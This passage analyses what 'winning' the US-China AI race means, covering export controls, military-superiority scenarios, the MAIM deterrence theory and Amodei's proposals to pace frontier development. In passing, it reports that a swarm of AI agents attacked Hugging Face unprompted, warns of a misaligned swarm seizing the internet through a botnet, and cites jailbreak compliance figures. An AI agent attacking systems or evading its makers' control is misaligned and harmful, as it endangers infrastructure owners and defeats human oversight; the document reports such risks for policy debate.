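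A simplified case shows why the test can favour selling to a rival. Suppose the world wants 100 units of AI computing power this year, 30 of them in the rival country, and American companies supply all 70 units elsewhere. If they may also sell to the rival, its laboratories buy 20 American units and 10 domestic ones, and the American share of the world market is 90 percent. If Washington bans those sales, the rival's chipmakers raise their output but can produce only 15 units. American companies then supply 70 of the 85 units sold worldwide, or about 82 percent. The ban halves the rival's computing power but also reduces America's market share by about eight points.

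Judged by market share, the ban is a mistake that could get worse. The rival's chipmakers have sold 50% more than they would have without it, and they can spend the income on better factories and then compete for customers in Brazil or Indonesia. For someone who measures victory by the lead in months, the ban is a success, because the rival now trains its models on half the computing power. People who agree that America must win can therefore disagree completely about whether to sell China chips, as members of both the Biden and Trump administrations have.

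The test is less clear when the chips and the model come from different countries. If a Kenyan datacentre runs a Chinese model on American chips, the United States wins in hardware and China wins in software. Selling American chips to a Chinese laboratory raises the American share of the chip market, but it may also help the laboratory make a model that takes customers from an American one. Measuring revenue also misses much of the use of Chinese models, because many Chinese developers give theirs away. The Cipher Brief reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them.

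The contributor to The Cipher Brief applies something close to Sacks's test and concludes that China is probably ahead. The contributor argues that the economic gains come from spreading AI through industry, where China competes on price, quantity and speed, and that being first at the frontier matters less. This assumes that AI has no single threshold beyond which the leader's advantage becomes decisive or permanent. If there is such a threshold, customers won before then may matter little, and chips sold to a rival could help it get there first. Much of the dispute over sales to China depends on whether this assumption is right. Market figures alone can't settle that, because the two sides disagree about what will happen after the period the figures cover.

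### Where the language came from

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay, Andreessen proposed that American and Western AI should dominate the globe, eventually including China. He summarized the strategy with Ronald Reagan's view of the Cold War, that we win and they lose. American AI could dominate inside China only if someone supplied it there, so his goal fits the market-share test better than it fits an embargo.

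In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a Washington Post op-ed that the only alternative to AI led by the United States and its allies was AI controlled by authoritarian governments. He mainly proposed better security at the laboratories, more datacentres and power, clearer rules on exports, and new international norms. Wang's advertisement appeared in the same newspaper in January 2025, and Trump signed the order on sustaining dominance two days later. That is too soon for the advertisement to have produced the order, and the timing is better evidence that the phrase was already in common use.

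The language is older than any of these texts. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, was blunter: "We have to dominate and set the rule of law." Of these statements, his comes closest to claiming control over others, since whoever sets the rule of law decides what everyone else may do, but he did not propose stopping anyone's research.

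Transformer's history draws on a study of how technology companies invoked a race with China and what they asked for when they did. The history's author wrote the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, and Coleman Snell. The requests varied widely. Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation. Palantir and Scale AI wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for more research money and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking tools. The race served as an argument for restricting China's supply of chips under Biden, and then for deregulation under Trump. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

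This variety is the study's most useful finding for the question of suppression, because people who wanted to hold China back and people who mainly wanted to be left alone used the same premise. The study also argues that the narrative may misrepresent China's aims and that it damages international cooperation.

Tracing who used an argument, and who profited from it, can show that the argument was convenient, but not that the speaker disbelieved it, and Transformer allows that some of these people are sincere. It also cannot show what the US government would have done if the companies had kept quiet. China had stated its ambition in its 2017 plan, and officials had their own reasons to take the plan seriously. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which its history names among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden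 administration's thinking about China. This doesn't discredit the chronology, which rests largely on public statements, but the judgements about motive and damage deserve more caution.

### Starving a rival by outselling it

One objection is that worldwide market dominance would stop a rival's program as surely as an embargo, because it would take away the sales that pay for the next training run. The losses could compound, since a laboratory with less money trains a smaller model and then loses more customers. A policy of selling American AI to everyone would then have the effect of closing Chinese laboratories, even if that was not its stated aim.

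How much American success abroad would weaken a Chinese AI developer depends on where the developer's money comes from. According to The Cipher Brief, MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad, from customers who pay to use its models in their own software. Losing those customers could ruin it. Zhipu AI gets over 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users and competes in the Chinese market, which Beijing could close to American products. Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud computing business, and DeepSeek publishes its models to attract researchers, so neither depends mainly on selling a model. A government can also fund a laboratory that has no customers. American success abroad might therefore put some Chinese developers out of business but not the strongest ones.

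Outcompeting a rival differs from suppressing it in the seller's aim, even when the result is the same. A laboratory that is losing customers can make a better product, cut its prices, find a patron or withdraw to its home market, and a seller who only wants its customers has no reason to stop it from doing whatever research it can pay for. Someone who wants the research stopped would have to block all of these options. The difference also matters to the rival government, which can tolerate a competitor's good products more easily than a foreign power determined to close its laboratories.

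Government help makes it harder to distinguish competition from suppression. Competition lawyers suspect a company of predatory pricing when it sells below cost in a way that is profitable only if a competitor goes out of business. A state that subsidises AI exports may lose money on every sale and still have innocent reasons, such as jobs, alliances or influence over standards. If it also required buyers to remove all Chinese models from their systems, there would be a stronger case for calling this suppression, though an ordinary company might also want an exclusive contract. Sales made to compete can also become a means of denying access later, because Washington can cut off a country that has come to depend on American chips. That would take a separate decision, and a government that cut off buyers too often would frighten its other customers into buying elsewhere.

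Washington's response to a subsidised Chinese rival would show most clearly what it wants. Suppose American companies supply 90 percent of the world's AI, while Beijing pays for one laboratory that has few customers but keeps up with the frontier. By Sacks's test, America would already have won and could leave that laboratory alone. But it would not have "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, because a challenger would remain, and more American exports would not remove a laboratory that does not depend on sales.

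## Superiority as decisive military advantage

A government that believes the first state to build very advanced AI will be able to overpower all the others cannot ignore a foreign laboratory that keeps up with the frontier, even if the laboratory has too few customers to concern an exporter. Aschenbrenner sets out the best-known version of this belief in *Situational Awareness*. He argues that automated research would soon produce far better weapons, which would easily win a conventional war and eventually defeat even a country with nuclear missiles.

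### From automated research to the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner expects AI to do the work of scientists, engineers and technicians, with billions of copies running at once, each much smarter than the best human researcher. He thinks that if a government set them to work on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century were replayed at that speed, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He also expects robots to take over factory work, so the leading country could build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

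Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap would do in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's technical lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth, sensors and tank sights. He leaves out the coalition's superior training and Iraq's mistakes, which also contributed, but the technology mattered a great deal.

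If a century of progress takes a decade, weapons improve ten times as fast as before, and a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner has roughly this lead in mind when he says that "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. But if the American lead is only two to three months, as The Cipher Brief's contributor says, it equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, and few wars have been decided by one side having weapons two years newer.

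Aschenbrenner gives a different argument that a short lead could be decisive. If AI improves fast enough, he writes, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems far above it. The leader could then act before building much hardware, by hacking a rival's armed forces to shut them down or using small swarms of drones to threaten to kill every enemy leader. The Gulf War is not much of a guide to this scenario, because the coalition fought with weapons that its members had spent years building and learning to use. The claim that a few months could be enough depends almost entirely on how fast AI would improve and how much damage software could do by itself.

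### Disarming a nuclear power

Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome that deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the rest. Missile defences would intercept whatever the enemy still managed to fire, since robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As an early example of such defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with, by his count, 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent.

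That figure still leaves a serious risk, because one percent of 300 warheads is three, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear power would therefore have to combine several methods. If the victim has 500 warheads and a surprise attack disables 95 percent of them, 25 remain. If the attacker's defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of those, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 22 percent. The attacker would have to rely on its own estimates, because it could not rehearse any of this against the real target.

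In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list several of the same possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide. They add a "fog of war machine", AI that generates elaborate deceptions so that an enemy cannot tell what is happening. They are more guarded than Aschenbrenner, writing that AI "might" do these things. They also note that the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down, and never achieved an impermeable defence. A threatened country can respond by building more warheads and decoys or by preparing to fire at the first sign of attack.

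Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require "godlike advances". That claim is plausible for a conventional war. Disarming a nuclear power without losing a city is much harder, and his examples do not show that AI would make anyone confident enough to try.

### Three uses for a military lead

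A government might want this kind of superiority to deter an attack, to win a war that has already begun (over Taiwan, for instance), or to stop a rival's AI program in peacetime by threatening or destroying its datacentres.

The three purposes require different degrees of superiority. Deterrence requires only that the rival expect to lose more than it would gain, which even a weaker state can often achieve. Winning a limited war requires an advantage where the fighting happens, which is roughly what "subnuclear dominance" would provide. Forcing a nuclear-armed country to close its laboratories would require something close to a "strategic monopoly" or a willingness to run terrible risks.

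Of these, only stopping the program is suppression. But winning a war for one purpose can allow a state to pursue another, even one it didn't have beforehand. The coalition fought in 1991 to free Kuwait, did so, and left Saddam Hussein in power. Its victory also made possible ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs under international inspection.

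Military preparations for one purpose can look like preparations for another. A country that can find every enemy submarine may say it wants this ability only for deterrence, but the enemy loses the means of retaliation whether or not that is true. Because weapons reveal little about their owner's intentions, what people say about their purpose becomes more important.

Aschenbrenner mostly writes about defence. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and use obedient robot police and nearly perfect lie detectors to make his rule at home permanent. He admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. He is also uneasy about anyone having such power, and writes that it would be hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition with it. He still wants America to lead so that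 it can deter an authoritarian power and limit what others may build, but he does not propose that it start a war for either purpose.

### The Commission and the Pentagon

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and datacentre companies, and priority for the project when supplies were scarce. Its stated goal was American leadership in AGI, but it did not say what America should then do to China's laboratories. The recommendation therefore neither calls for suppressing those laboratories nor rules it out.

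Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who criticize the proposal, describe it more starkly, as a plan to build superintelligence and gain what they call a "strategic monopoly." Their reading is understandable, since the original Manhattan Project gave the United States the monopoly that Russell and von Neumann wanted to exploit. But the comparison is weak evidence of the proposal's purpose, because the Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb and ended with the bombing of Japan.

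The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 focuses more on armed forces than on laboratories. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, called for military dominance in AI and an "AI-first" force. He wanted the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, and he ordered projects ranging from battle management to office work. These measures would help American troops fight, and might deter an enemy by making those troops more formidable, but they would not directly slow a Chinese training run. Like Trump's memorandum of June 2026, the strategy leaves open whether the United States should suppress rival programs. "Dominance" is at least as consistent with wanting to win a war as with wanting to prevent a rival from building AI.

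### What Bessent and Trump said in September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to Aschenbrenner's claim at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, and indicated that America's large defence budget would not protect it. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, also quotes him saying that "nothing else would matter" if China were to "pull away". The report takes the remarks to be aimed at Americans who object to datacentres near their homes. In June he had told the Economic Club of New York that AI's biggest risk was China getting ahead.

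These statements are about what would happen to America if China had the advantage. Bessent did not say what America would do to China if the positions were reversed, and his premise does not imply an answer. The United States could keep China from gaining the advantage by staying level with it or slightly ahead, while Chinese laboratories continued to work. Someone who thinks that even a small Chinese lead would be fatal might want a wider margin and might try to get it by holding China back, but in these remarks Bessent neither called for that nor ruled it out.

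Two Republicans in Congress used more colourful language at an event on export controls in June, two days after Bessent's New York speech. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Peter Parker his powers, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks called the race a moral one that America could not afford to lose to its biggest adversary. The event was about what China should be allowed to buy, which suggests that the two men had denying China technology in mind. Mast's comparison gives his reason for trusting America and not China with the power of AI, but it doesn't cover what America should do with that power.

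On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. When reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day, he said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He repeated the phrase in capitals on 14 September, in a Truth Social post against critics of AI and datacentres. On 22 September he used it again at the United Nations, adding "SI", for superintelligence, and claimed that America was ahead of China "by a lot".

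The phrase does not specify what the winner wins. Read alongside Aschenbrenner, it could mean global military dominance, but Trump's own comparisons at the UN were economic. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying that AI could become bigger than the industrial revolution and the internet. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, so in that speech he was resisting limits on America rather than announcing limits for China. In Ireland he had suggested, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), that winning would help to deal with AI's dangers, but he did not explain how. His remark is compatible with expecting the leader to control everybody else's AI, and also with merely wanting American companies to find the problems first.

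Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was equally vague that weekend. He told CNN that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China and that this was "a threat to every single American". He was arguing against hasty regulation at home, and his argument would work just as well if the threat he meant was unemployment.

### The strategy of monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a strategy in which a single project gains exclusive control of advanced AI so that its owner could reshape world affairs on its own terms. They also mention a milder variant, an international consortium resembling the Baruch Plan, but they think it has attracted less interest among policymakers than the American version.

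The monopoly would come from what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. If the process went fast enough to produce superintelligence, the state that started it might gain a strategic monopoly, and its first-mover advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

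They reject the strategy, partly because they expect rivals to prevent it. They picture the American project as a desert compound where top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, work with chips the government has commandeered. Rivals could see the compound by satellite and hit it with missiles. They expect China to act before the United States could dictate terms to it, and China would have a second reason to act if it feared that the Americans might lose control of the AI.

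From this they derive a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covertly spoiling its training runs or attacking its datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this situation. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

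They also reject the monopoly because its owner might lose it. They believe that starting a recursion at full speed would very likely lead to loss of control, and they worry that officials who fear defeat would accept a risk of ten percent or more. Ten percent is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

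Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want any great power to gain lasting superiority, but they accept suppression, because they want each power to be able to halt another's most dangerous project. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage or the threat of it would stop a Chinese or an American bid for dominance. Chinese laboratories could continue much of their frontier research as long as they did not seem close to a breakthrough that would leave everyone else helpless.

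Whether the threat of sabotage would work depends on what rivals can see and how quickly they can act. A project in hidden or hardened sites, or one whose AI improved decisively in a few weeks, might succeed before anyone agreed that it had begun. A state confident that it could hide its project and control its AI would have less to fear from sabotage or from AI recursively improving itself, so the two main arguments against seeking a monopoly would give it little reason to hold back.

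### Whether there is a threshold

All of this matters much less if AI never gives anyone a decisive lead. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that AI improves continuously and competitors copy one another's advances, whereas a country either has the atomic bomb or lacks it. Armed forces also don't need the best model in the world, only models that have been tested, certified and built into working equipment. The advantage may go to whichever country can test, certify and install such models fastest across its whole force. The contributor thinks America is badly placed to do this, because its military can take over a year to certify a vendor and a model.

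RAND's 2025 paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, is more cautious. Mitre and Predd include the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" among the five problems, but they observe that scientific breakthroughs have rarely produced decisive weapons immediately, with nuclear weapons an exception. They also observe that an institution's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than being first to discover it.

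People who expect AI to speed up its own development reply that a smooth process can still open an enormous gap. Suppose the leader starts an intelligence recursion that makes research ten times faster, and its rival reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If both now advance at the new speed, the rival stays three months behind, but that lag represents a gap in ability ten times larger than it did before. The gap would grow if the recursion kept accelerating, and shrink if both sides eventually reached some limit on progress.

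The reply weakens the first half of the objection, because decisive superiority does not require crossing a threshold. The coalition in 1991 had many gradual improvements that Iraq lacked. The half about adoption is stronger. A better design for a submarine detector is no use until someone has built thousands of detectors and put them in the sea, and recursive self-improvement inside a datacentre would not obviously speed this up. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories, which would also take time to build. Hacking is the main exception, since a cyberweapon needs no factory, and this is probably why he puts it first when explaining how a lead of only months might be enough.

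Aschenbrenner warns that China could close the gap through theft. If it stole a copy of an automated AI researcher, it could immediately start using AI to build better AI, and might overtake the United States by being less cautious. He therefore thinks America's advantage depends at least as much on its labs' security as on the quality of their research.

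## Superiority as time to make AI safe

If a reckless rival can overtake a careful leader, as Aschenbrenner fears, then caution uses up part of a lead, and a country with a longer lead can be more cautious and still stay ahead. Some people want America to stay ahead largely for this reason. In an interview that Schneider (2025) published that February in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be in front.

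Amodei feared that if the United States and China were evenly matched, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep going. An American law that slowed American companies would then let China jump ahead, an objection to AI laws that he called "absolutely correct". He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by trying to "hold back your adversary". Accelerating leaves less time for care, whereas export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He therefore wanted more export controls, including a ban on the H20, an Nvidia chip that was then legal to sell to China. He acknowledged that the whole approach might prove futile.

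Amodei's stated aim was suppression, since he wanted the controls to slow Chinese laboratories. But he wanted to delay those laboratories rather than close them, and only for a limited period. He thought the balance of power would matter most in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within ten to fifteen years anyway. He also said he would be happy to see the Chinese company DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods.

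### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Fifteen months later, the hypothetical two years had become a policy goal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, argued that America and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted soon, and described two scenarios for 2028.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls. American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing. American laboratories release abilities in 2028 that China doesn't get until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese companies hardly compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open or relaxed the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has deployed them across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has deployed its own. Huawei and Alibaba operate datacentres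 running cheap, adequate models across much of the developing world.

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asked the American government to act against chip smuggling and Chinese laboratories' use of foreign datacentres, and to close gaps in the rules on chipmaking tools. It wanted a law stating plainly that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal. It also supported the export program for American AI, partly to deny Chinese companies footholds abroad. This too is suppression by denial, and Anthropic stated it as an aim, writing that tighter controls would lower China's compute ceiling and "correspondingly slow their AI advances".

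In the interview, Amodei had set aside a quarter of the lead for safety work, but Anthropic's paper does not specify how many months to set aside. The company expected a long lead to deter aggression, give democracies "breathing room" to write the rules for AI, and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It also expected safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead, and repeated Amodei's argument that a close race would push companies to release models early and make governments reluctant to regulate. A government could pursue nearly all of these benefits without slowing any American laboratory.

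Anthropic gave evidence that safety depends on who leads. It reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse more than loss of control. They also describe laboratories that were already behind, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese developers would behave if they led.

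The company also expected "an ongoing contest for advantage" and rejected the image of a race with a finish line. Amodei implied in his interview that holding China back would matter most for a few years, but if the contest has no end, it is harder to say when America could stop doing so.

### What the "Pace the Frontier" essays ask for

By September 2026 Amodei thought that American companies, including his own, should slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' wishes, could take over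 the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He now believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he did not mean halting training or technical progress.

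Amodei asked frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and he asked governments to require the other companies to do the same. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, so this step needs the government's help, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as an antitrust waiver.

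Amodei asked the United States and its allies to hold China back. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures: restrict sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to datacentres, and prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei also wanted penalties for distillation. He believed these steps could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

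He wanted agreements with China, starting with narrow ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the examples of a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Broader agreements would create a global standards body and set a mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The broadest would be a full pause, which he thought unlikely. Kumari reports that he would accept an agreement only if each side could verify it well, or if it was limited enough that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage.

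In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed that the US Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier through a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency said so. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version for itself, with safety research exempt. It had also delayed pretraining, the large first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

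Amodei restated his September position on China, that America should seek coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three bills to that end, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Part of Amodei's plan is to use a longer lead to secure limits on everyone, a coalition strategy he develops in other essays.

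### The arithmetic of the lead

A simple formula shows when a leader can afford to slow down. Let *L* be the lead, counted in months of the leader's normal progress. Let *p* be the number of months for which the leader stops, *r* the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's normal pace, and *m* the margin the leader insists on keeping. While the leader stands still, the rival gains *r* months of progress every month, so the whole stop costs *r* × *p*. The leader can afford it if

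*L* − *r·p* ≥ *m*.

Amodei's 2025 example passes easily. With a 24-month lead, a 6-month stop and a rival moving at the leader's pace (*r* = 1), America ends up 18 months ahead, which exceeds the 12-month margin. With a lead of only 4 months, the same stop would leave it 2 months behind. If the lead is 8 months and the leader wants to stop for 12 and remain at least 4 ahead, the rival can make at most 4 months of progress during the stop, so *r* must be one third or less.

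A leader can stop for at most (*L* − *m*)/*r*. A country that wants more time than its lead allows has to accept a shorter slowdown, slow the rival, or get the rival to slow down with it.

Amodei wants American companies to slow down rather than stop. If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal pace, a slowdown of length *p* shrinks its lead by (*r* − *s*) × *p*. Against a rival moving at full speed, delaying a dangerous capability by a year shrinks the lead by 12 months, whether the leader stops for one year or works at half speed for two. If both countries slow to the same pace, *r* equals *s* and the lead doesn't shrink, however long the slowdown lasts.

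A joint slowdown is vulnerable to cheating. If both countries agree to stop while the leader is 8 months ahead and wants to keep a 4-month lead, it has four months to find out whether the rival is secretly continuing at full speed. Amodei's condition about verification is roughly that the slower the inspectors are, the smaller the limit a nervous leader can accept.

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but it may depend on what the leader does. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by distilling American models, and they cannot distil a model that does not exist yet. If much of a rival's speed comes from copying, the rival will slow down as it catches up with a leader that has stopped, and the lead will shrink by less than *r* × *p*. The formula can also underestimate the loss, since a rival that suddenly sees a chance to overtake may spend more and work harder.

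A slowdown also leaves the leader with less time to slow down again when the next dangerous model arrives. If the rival is slower, the leader can regain some of its lead, but not quickly. If the rival moves at three-quarters of the leader's speed (*r* = 0.75), a six-month stop shortens the lead by 4.5 months, and the leader needs 18 months at full speed to recover them.

The formula also treats a country as a single laboratory. Amodei writes that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone will probably lose its place to another American company well before China catches up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. America would have kept its lead over China without Anthropic, but Anthropic might have lost its own position, which is why the second step of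 Amodei's plan needs a law or an antitrust waiver. Finally, *p* measures only the number of months, and researchers might learn very little about controlling AI in that time.

### How long the American lead is

Estimates of the lead run from two months to two years, partly because people measure different things. The Cipher Brief's contributor compared frontier models and put the lead at two to three months. Anthropic also compared frontier models in May 2026, estimating a lead of "at least several months" and calling such estimates necessarily uncertain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

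The longest estimate of America's lead is based on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and converts this into a lead of one to two years. American models should be that far ahead if both countries use their chips equally well and neither copies the other. If the models are only a few months apart, China must be making up the difference through copying, smuggled chips, rented foreign datacentres or clever engineering.

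Test scores are also hard to convert into a lead in time. A five-point gap on a benchmark could represent a month of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores are rising, so it is more useful to measure how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. That lead also varies by test. Kumari cites figures from the measurement company Larridin, reported in Fortune, according to which several Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones, while American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. The American lead might therefore be large in cyberweapons even if there is none in routine coding.

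*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei's "lead" is shorthand. A country can lead in mathematics, cyber defence, robotics or factory use, and different countries may hold these leads. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it makes a specific difference to what one side can do to the other, and if that advantage works reliably, at scale, and for longer than it takes to release the next model. He is right that the term is shorthand. Amodei's argument probably depends on a lead in AI that can do AI research, since that is where Amodei expects progress to escape its makers' control.

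The table applies the formula to leads of different lengths. It assumes that the leader stops completely and insists on keeping three months of its lead, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Longest stop if the rival moves at full pace | Longest stop if the rival moves at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Upper end of The Cipher Brief contributor's estimate | None | None |
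| 6 months | Lower figure in Amodei's ceiling of November 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Upper figure in that ceiling, and the lower end of Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | Amodei's 2025 example, and the upper end of Anthropic's goal | 21 months | 42 months |

By Amodei's own figures, the "extra year or two" he wants is therefore longer than America's lead allows unless China is much slower. With a 12-month lead and a three-month margin, a one-year stop works only if *r* is at most 0.75, and a two-year stop only if it is at most 0.375. With a six-month lead, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.125.

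His concrete proposals would cause far less delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. If the rule did not slow China at all, a country six months ahead would still be four months ahead at the first milestone and between one and two and a half months ahead at the second. A country twelve months ahead would keep most of its lead at both.

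Anthropic's voluntary steps would reduce America's lead over China by even less. Lifland's model puts the loss from the 14-day wait at two to four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay in pretraining would take only two or three days off the lead, because a company's research continues while the big training run waits. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei, according to Freedom Bunker, called the six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The delay may well have a substantial effect on Anthropic's sales, but its effect on the national lead is small.

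### Slowing down while pulling ahead

The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks America to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time, and never resolves the tension. The two requests are arithmetically compatible, because tighter chip controls would lower *r* or raise *L*, and either would allow a longer slowdown. Amodei gives essentially this answer in the September essay, where he says that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to get the breathing room they need to pace effectively (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He had already acknowledged to ChinaTalk that being careful and staying ahead are in tension, and said that export controls could get around the trade-off "to some extent".

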